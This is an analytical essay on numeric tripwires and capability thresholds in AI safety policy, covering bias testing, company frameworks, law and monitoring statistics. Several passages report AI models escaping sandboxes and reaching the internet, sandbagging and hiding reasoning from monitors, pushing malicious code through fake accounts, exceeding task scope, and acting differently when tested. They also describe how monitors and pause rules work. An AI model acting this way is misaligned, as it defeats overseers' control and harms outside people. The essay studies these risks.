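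Suppose the chatbot company sends 2,000 refund requests under two sets of names. In 60 pairs, the chatbot grants the refund under only one name, and 40 of those 60 favor the first set. If the names made no difference, the 60 pairs would split about evenly, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of 7.7. The gap here is 20, or 2.6 standard deviations. A split of 30 and 30 would suggest random variation in the chatbot's decisions, which the company can measure by sending some requests twice under the same name.

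The four-fifths rule would be far too loose here. If the chatbot grants about half of the requests, a gap of 20 in 2,000 gives a ratio of 0.98, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Because the requests are otherwise identical, differences in the customers' circumstances cannot explain a consistent gap, so the company could reasonably set its tolerance at one percentage point or less. It should use many names in each set, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

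OpenAI's researchers applied this idea to ordinary conversations in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). They varied the name attached to requests and had a language model check the differences between answers for harmful stereotypes. The rate of harmful stereotypes was about 0.1% overall, and up to about 1% in some kinds of task with older models. The grading model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race. At a rate of 0.1%, the chatbot company would need 10,000 pairs to expect ten harmful stereotypes, which is also the number of ordinary violations it expects in its daily sample of 1,000 conversations.

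Testers can measure political slant with pairs of mirrored requests, such as asking for the case for a Democratic policy and then for the Republican one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, and a Claude model graded whether both answers were equally helpful and thorough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. If each pair either passed or failed, the gap between 94% and 95% would be about one standard error, and the gap between 89% and 94% would be almost five.

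OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader scored the answers for faults such as expressing a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. At that rate, a daily sample of 1,000 conversations would contain fewer than one such answer every ten days, so live sampling would detect a change very slowly.

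Both companies graded their own models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor baseline for a current product. Mirrored political requests are also a less exact test than changing a name, because the evidence may favor one side, and good answers will then be less symmetrical. The chatbot company could set its limit on the change from an approved version's score, and have people grade some of the same pairs to check whether the grader is itself slanted.

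## Dangerous-capability triggers in company policies and law

Federal regulations give employers a numeric threshold, four-fifths, for one kind of unfairness. Comparable numbers are rare for the most serious dangers from AI, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. Developers' policies rely instead on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that nine companies had such thresholds as of August 2025. METR noted that xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

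### Thresholds written in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

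OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither condition contains a number, and two careful evaluators could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

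Anthropic and Google DeepMind defined their 2025 thresholds similarly. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google DeepMind's framework based its thresholds for several kinds of misuse on whether a model would add to expected harm at a severe scale.

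Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used fixed limits to decide when to examine a model more closely. Anthropic committed to a full assessment once a model's "effective compute", a measure of training that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold since the last one. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment, so small updates could not postpone it forever. Google DeepMind planned regular tests with an alert threshold meant to be triggered before a model could reach the dangerous level.

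Developers have a good reason to state thresholds in words rather than numbers. A threshold concerns what somebody could do with the model, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that. The score also depends on the tools, prompts and time that testers give the model. But nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate or detection delay of a verbal threshold, and a company under commercial pressure can interpret one in its own favor.

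### From test scores to a judgment

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on early test results and experts' assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

A rule that applies whenever a company "cannot rule out" a danger takes effect at a much lower probability than one that requires proof. The earlier cost formula can justify this lower threshold. If needless precautions cost $1 million and an unprotected Critical model would cause $99 million of harm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is Critical reaches 1%.

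The final judgment came 25 days later, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The training data might have contained some of the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra succeeded far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user administrator rights.

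A fixed limit on either benchmark would have worked badly. A score of 100% cannot rise further, and leaked answers could push a weaker model over the limit. On a test of 20 flaws, a model that solves half on average has a standard deviation of 2.2, so 10 successes are hard to distinguish from 13. The experts' demonstrations are better evidence, because a working attack on a protected system is close to what the threshold describes. However, OpenAI does not say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion, so outsiders cannot easily check this judgment or predict the next one.

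Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

This complicates the comparison of the two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the grader relied partly on the written reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. A test of the models' actions suggests that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard tasks, and Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the trials that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did.

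OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The threshold therefore determined how much protection OpenAI had to provide. Both the threshold and the standard for sufficient protection were defined in words rather than numbers.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI did publish numeric limits. In its Risk Management Framework of August 20, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. The first used an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The second used MASK, a benchmark of honesty, on which a model's dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2.

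xAI (2025) kept both limits in the version of December 30 and repeated a plan to add more. Instead, the next version dropped them. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 explains how the company assesses risks and decides whether to accept them, without either number. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers but attaches no values to them there, and it says the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI may still use numeric limits in documents that it does not publish.

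The loss is smaller than it looks, because neither number measured a dangerous capability. The first measured how often the model's safeguards failed. If a new version became a far better virologist but still answered 4% of the restricted questions, it would still pass, even though each of those answers would be more dangerous. The rate also gives a crucial laboratory step the same weight as a minor detail. It also doesn't account for determined users who reword a question and ask again. If each rewording had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried 17 times would have an even chance of getting an answer.

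xAI did list benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill, including practical virology and professional hacking challenges. It set no limits on those.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI used it to gauge the risk of people losing control of a model, reasoning that deception raises that risk. The connection is weak, because a model could be honest in conversation and still get around a security barrier, as OpenAI's long-running model did. The limit was also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of test cases would pass. xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

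Such rates also can't be compared between companies, because the tests cover different subjects and may differ greatly in difficulty. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. The remaining 8.5% is above xAI's 5% limit, but that limit applies to a different test, and OpenAI has further filters behind the model's own refusals.

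Anyone who sees a test result can tell whether the model passed a numeric threshold, even a poorly chosen one, but they can't do this when the standard is "overall judgment". Few companies offer such a threshold. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had set neither a quantitative risk tolerance nor a capability threshold at which they would pause development. The ratings apply to published documents, so a company with careful private procedures could score poorly.

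Raman, Madkour and colleagues addressed the same gap in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies had promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. The paper advises them to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are limited and models are changing quickly. xAI's experience supports this advice only in part. Companies can refine a rough limit on a relevant metric with each revision, but even a precise limit on restricted questions would not have measured what xAI's model could do.

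### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most concrete trigger of 2026 followed a containment failure in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal service the models had misused became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began handling the episode as a security incident the next day. Its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

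OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a broader system:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams.
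4. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is a tripwire in the full sense, although its number limits the response time and not the model's behavior. The English health regulator had no such deadline for Mid Staffordshire's explanations. Unlike an ordinary alarm, this tripwire defaults to a pause when there is doubt. But a team that dislikes interruptions could become too quick to call alerts false, so somebody outside it should later recheck a sample of the dismissed ones. OpenAI does not say how many alerts it receives or how many are false. It says monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

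OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags the concerning activity. Together with the other half hour, this means a model could continue for about an hour even if everyone met both targets.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a September 20 incident in which a model in training used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If the alert was in the top-priority class, the August rule called for a pause well over an hour earlier. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

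Most of that delay came after a person had started the review, so faster detection would have helped little. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the system now automatically stops the work and pages security staff if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. If that control fails, the output of the frontier models also stops.

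Automatic stopping suits this metric because a model that should have no internet connection has a baseline of zero. One confirmed connection is enough evidence, as one unapproved version of Grok's instructions would be. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown for AI systems. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. The case for keeping a person in the decision is stronger for subtler signs of misbehavior, which ordinary work can also produce.

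### Stopping a run or a release

OpenAI also acted several times without a published numeric limit. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

A month later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was due to power ChatGPT and Codex the following month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the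 model stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions honestly.

The decision contrasts with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI trusted users' approval over its testers' doubts. In 2026, it had specific metrics for the behavior that worried it and a previous version to compare against. Comparing versions doesn't require an absolute definition of safe behavior, and it can prevent gradual decline if every new model has to match the best earlier one.

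A standing rule that a new model be "no worse than the predecessor" requires a margin. If the new model is as good as the old one on two independent evaluations with finely graded scores, it will still score lower on at least one of them three times out of four by chance. The company could set the margin from the variation between repeated runs of the old model.

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI proposed a different kind of control for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Unlike a tripwire, which lets work continue until something looks wrong, a safety case requires somebody to keep showing that the risk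 is acceptable. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behavior that earlier evidence did not cover.

### What the law requires after release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. xAI quotes this definition, but its August framework had used a limit of 100 deaths.

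These figures describe the harm to prevent, so nobody can chart them daily and respond when they rise. The statute leaves each large developer to define the capability thresholds that would warn of such harm, publish them in a framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can drop a numeric limit as long as it does so publicly.

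After release, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numeric threshold for substantial modification, so the developer has to judge whether an update needs a new report.

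The European Union divides the work similarly. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers but choose the measures themselves. They must also keep monitoring their models after release and report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, as The Next Web notes.

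xAI bases parts of its June 2026 framework on the Code. It promises a full assessment of each frontier model at least once a year and lists four events that may prompt a smaller one:

- the release of an updated model;
- a serious incident;
- a new use or integration that materially increases the risk;
- a reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has materially changed.

Monitoring after release may include user feedback, anonymous reports, and searches of public forums and known malware. The list of trigger events is sensible, but a change to the instructions given to a model might not count as an updated model. Both of Grok's 2025 failures began with such changes. In that case, the first clear trigger would be a serious incident, after the harm had occurred.

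The clearest numbers in either law concern computing power. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's law applies above 10²⁶. These thresholds are easy to check, but they determine which models the rules cover and are a poor guide to how a model behaves. A vendor could disable a safety filter without changing the number of training operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the legal requirements, relies on these compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework does not, and it may also define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could be subject to one document's requirements without reaching a threshold in the other.

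The table shows what the main numbers in these policies and laws apply to.

| Source | Number | What it limits or defines |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August and December 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered |
| xAI, August and December 2025 | Below 1 in 2 | Dishonesty on MASK |
| xAI, June 2026 | At least once a year | Time between full risk assessments |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 30 minutes | Time to show that a top-priority alert is false |
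| OpenAI, November 2026 | 35 seconds | Time from a stop instruction to the end of a research model's output |
| California | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Harm that counts as catastrophic |
| California and the EU | 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations | Training that brings a model under the rules |

Only the first two apply to a model's behavior, and xAI's latest framework no longer includes them in its criteria for accepting risk.

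### A trigger for updates

Yearly assessments and incident reports do not cover the changes vendors make to models in between. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall propose a three-part trigger covering capability, drift and components. Their numbers are illustrative, so a vendor or regulator adopting it would have to choose its own.

Under one possible rule, the vendor repeats its safety evaluation if a dangerous-capability score rises by five percentage points, if more than 5% of answers to a fixed set of prompts differ from those of the last fully evaluated version, or if anyone replaces a safety-related component, such as a filter.

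The conditions cover different failures. An update that raised a hacking score from 40% to 46% would meet the first. Several updates that each changed 1% of the answers could together meet the second, because each new version is compared with the last evaluated version, not the one just before it. Replacing a filter would meet the third immediately, before any user had received a harmful answer. The edit that made Grok bring up South Africa would also have required a new evaluation if the vendor counted the system prompt as a component and its software had detected the edit.

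The drift limit is the hardest to set. In Usama and Qadir's tests, batching alone altered well over 5% of chat answers even though the models hadn't changed, so a 5% limit would be exceeded all the time. The vendor could instead compare definite decisions, such as whether the model refuses a request, and set the limit above the normal variation between runs. Prompts about weapons or hacking would need their own limit, because an overall average could hide a large change in how the model answers them.

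The component part of the rule needs no statistics, but a vendor that adjusts its servers every week would have to evaluate the model constantly unless the rule named the components that count. The vendor could run a short set of probes after every routine change and save the full evaluation for changes to weights, filters and standing instructions.

Customers could check only some of this themselves. They can measure drift with their own probe sets and, if the contract allows it, test some capabilities with public benchmarks. But they cannot see when a vendor replaces a filter or confirm that the served model is the one that was evaluated. To check for component changes, a regulator would need access to the vendor's change records.

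## Whether rare and severe harms can be given numeric tripwires

Company policies mostly describe capability thresholds in words, so anyone who wants a numeric tripwire for severe harm first has to find something to count. There are three candidates. The first is a model's score on a fixed capability test, such as the share of a set of hacking challenges it solves. The second is how often a model does something forbidden during tests, such as breaking out of its sandbox. The third is the number of real conversations that a classifier flags as possible serious misuse, such as a request for help with a dangerous virus.

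The table compares these signals with a bias tripwire on a hiring tool.

| | Bias tripwire | Capability test | Conduct rate | Usage flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Ratio of selection rates | Share of dangerous tasks solved | Share of test runs with a forbidden action | Flagged conversations per day |
| Baseline | Equal rates, or the approved version's gap | The last model's score, which normally rises | The approved version's rate on the same tasks | The recent count, mostly false flags |
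| Response | Check whether the tool measures what the job requires | Strengthen safeguards or delay release | Restrict the model's access and retrain it | Review the conversation and block the account |
| What is missing | Often, data on applicants' groups | A firm link between the score and harm | Knowledge of how the model acts outside tests | Enough true cases to count |

Conduct rates are the closest to a bias metric. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and hold back the new one if its rate exceeds the old one's by more than a set tolerance. But the samples are often small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in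 nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. If the next version did the same in four of 43 runs, the improvement would be only about 1.5 standard deviations. The rate also gives all nine runs equal weight, however much harm each did.

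Capability scores are harder to use because developers expect them to rise. An alarm triggered by any increase would go off at almost every release, so the developer has to compare the score with a fixed level and explain why danger begins there. Once a score passes that level, it also tends to stay above it. An employer can repair a biased tool and restore the ratio, but a developer seldom makes its next model less capable. A capability tripwire therefore needs several levels, each with its own response.

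Usage flags resemble the chatbot company's count of rule-breaking answers, except that the events may be thousands of times rarer.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose a vendor serves 10 million conversations a day and tests its model 1,000 times without a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean tests would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tests therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the vendor would need about three million tests without a failure.

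The 30,000 figure assumes that the tests resemble ordinary conversations, and better test design can reduce it. The vendor could instead test only situations that could lead to serious harm, then multiply the model's failure rate in those tests by an estimate, from live traffic, of how often such situations arise. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 presents a dangerous situation, or 100 a day. A 0.3% failure rate would then cause about one failure every three days. But this result covers only the dangerous situations that somebody thought to include, and even one failure every three days is too many if each could kill people.

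Real misuse is also hard to count, because when it is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be false. Suppose ten of a model's 10 million daily conversations involve serious misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. Each day it would flag about nine conversations correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

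If misuse doubles, the daily count of flags rises by nine. Chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 100, so nobody would notice the increase. The vendor would have to average the count over roughly 1,100 days, or three years, before nine extra flags a day amounted to three standard deviations. That assumes the false-positive rate stays constant. If it rose from 0.1000% to 0.1001%, perhaps because a university assigned a new biology course, the change would add ten flags a day and look just like a doubling of misuse.

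The raw flag count is almost useless as a tripwire for rare misuse, although each true flag may still be valuable to the person who reads it.

### Second-stage review and precursors

A vendor can pass the flags to a slower, more accurate reviewer, usually a stronger language model. If this second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, about eight true flags and ten false ones remain each day. The standard deviation of the daily count falls from 100 to about four, and a doubling of misuse adds eight flags a day. By Lorden's approximation, a CUSUM with one false alarm a year would detect the doubling in about four days.

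People can also read the remaining flags. At five minutes each, 18 flags take an hour and a half, while 10,000 would occupy more than 100 full-time reviewers for a day.

These gains depend on the second stage making different mistakes from the first. Both may flag a virologist's legitimate question. If the second stage keeps 5% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 500 remain, and the CUSUM takes three months to detect the doubling. The vendor should therefore measure the second stage's error rate on conversations that the first has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

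Linking conversations from the same account helps too. If a malicious user has 20 conversations about a weapon, the classifier will almost certainly flag at least three. For an innocent user with 20 conversations, the chance of three false flags is about one in a million, provided the flags are independent. The virologist's flags won't be independent, and a malicious user can spread the work over many accounts.

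Anthropic searched transcripts in two stages after discovering that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That scan left out some transcripts because Anthropic did not realize those models also had internet access. A fourth incident turned up in the omitted transcripts in August.

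Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is a useful check, but four incidents are too few to measure what share of incidents the search misses. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding incidents that began in some other way.

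Another way to deal with rarity is to count *precursors*, events that tend to come before the harm and happen more often. For misuse, these could be attempts to disguise a restricted request. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains such an attempt and the original classifier catches 90% of them, producing 900 true flags a day among 10,000 false ones. If the attempts doubled, there would be another 900 true flags a day. That is an increase of more than eight standard deviations, so the vendor would see it the same day.

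The drawback is that precursors can change without a change in harm, and vice versa. Disguised requests may double because a television drama has made thousands of people curious, and a trained attacker who gets what they need on the first attempt leaves no precursor. A jump in precursors is a good reason to read more conversations, but a steady count is weak evidence that misuse is steady.

A tripwire set at one event works for precursors that should never happen, such as a model under test reaching the internet. The same tripwire on the final harm, such as one death from a weapon, would trip only after the harm had occurred.

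### When the count is zero

A usage count can also stay low because the classifier isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026.

False positives could have exposed the fault. The contractors had about 400,000 conversations a day on average, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would have produced about 400 flags a day. A count of zero would have clearly indicated a fault, as it did when the Mayo Clinic's nerve-fiber algorithm stopped receiving scans. But the chart would have had to show the contractors' flags separately.

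A vendor can set two simple tripwires for this. One compares the number of conversations scanned with the number served, and goes off if the two differ. The other sends a few harmless test requests through every route into the model each day. The classifier should always flag these requests, so the tripwire goes off if any of them passes. Both tripwires have a known baseline, and neither requires real misuse.

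### Margins below a capability threshold

A capability score should set off an alarm well before the model becomes dangerous, partly because people can make a model more capable without changing it. A better prompt, a new tool or more computing time may let it solve tasks that it failed during testing, so the score can be out of date even without an update from the vendor.

Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 70% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. It could work out the margin as follows:

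- Better prompts and tools might add 10 points after testing.
- The model gains about two points a month from updates, and the developer tests it every three months, which adds 6 points.
- With 200 tasks and a score near 50%, two standard deviations of chance variation are about 7 points.

These add up to 23 points, so the alarm should go off at 47%. At two points a month, the model would normally reach that score almost a year before it reached 70%. That would be very early to stop development, but a reasonable time to begin more thorough tests. Adding more tasks would reduce only the last item. The first is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on methods that nobody has invented yet.

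Raman and colleagues also recommend conservative limits, because testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability. They suggest setting some thresholds well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway to it, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, which it cannot recall once people have downloaded them. They also argue for setting some thresholds without regard to the model's safeguards, since users can often get around these or remove them with further training.

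No safety margin makes a tripwire work if the test can no longer measure how capable the model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability had saturated too, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

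A developer can prepare for saturation by replacing a test before scores approach the maximum, say at 80%, and running the same models on the old and new tests to connect the two scales. Otherwise it may have to rely on much weaker evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that in February, with most of its autonomy tests saturated, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree.

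A margin also depends on ability growing steadily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and behavior change suddenly as models get larger among its limitations. A model that gained 30 points in one release would jump over the whole margin, so the developer has to test each new model before staff start using it, regardless of the testing schedule.

The third difficulty is that models may act differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, only 100 of them provide any information about its normal behavior. The highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day in the earlier example. An update that only made the model better at recognizing tests would look like an improvement in its behavior.

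Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI results, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. Testers cannot tell which from the conduct rate alone, but they could make some tests harder to recognize, for example by replaying real work sessions, and check whether the rate rises.

Deliberate misuse adds a problem that better tests cannot solve. An adversary who knows a limit can stay below it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that an adversary can also do nothing unusual until the system has passed its assessment.

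### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR published its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

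The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

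For a tripwire, the doubt about detection matters more than the agreement about the rating. A "low" reading is informative only if the methods would probably have given a different reading had the risk been high. Suppose they return "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 10% should then lower it only to about 8% after a "low" reading. If the methods returned "low" in just 5% of high-risk cases, the same reading should lower it to about 0.6%.

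METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It doubted how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the model might recognize tests and because the assessment had missed some misbehavior.

Developers can measure this sensitivity to some extent. They can train models to misbehave in known ways, hand them to assessors who don't know which models are faulty, and count how many the assessors find. If the assessors find all ten out of ten, the method probably catches at least 74% of faults like those, though this may not hold for accidental faults.

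The reviewers' reason for agreeing with Anthropic is also temporary. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. The developer then depends on its capability tests to detect when the risk is no longer low, and Anthropic's tests were saturating.

### Numbers or judgment

The best argument for a numeric trigger is that a company can commit to it before it knows what it would lose by acting on it. Once a model is finished and a competitor has just released its own, managers have strong reasons to doubt evidence of danger. A number chosen a year earlier makes that evidence harder to dismiss and lets outsiders check whether the company kept its word. Raman and colleagues sensibly propose a standard under which several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

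A dispute about AI's effect on AI research shows what happens without such agreement. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

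Outsiders can do little to settle the matter. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public having to trust either the company or the reviewer.

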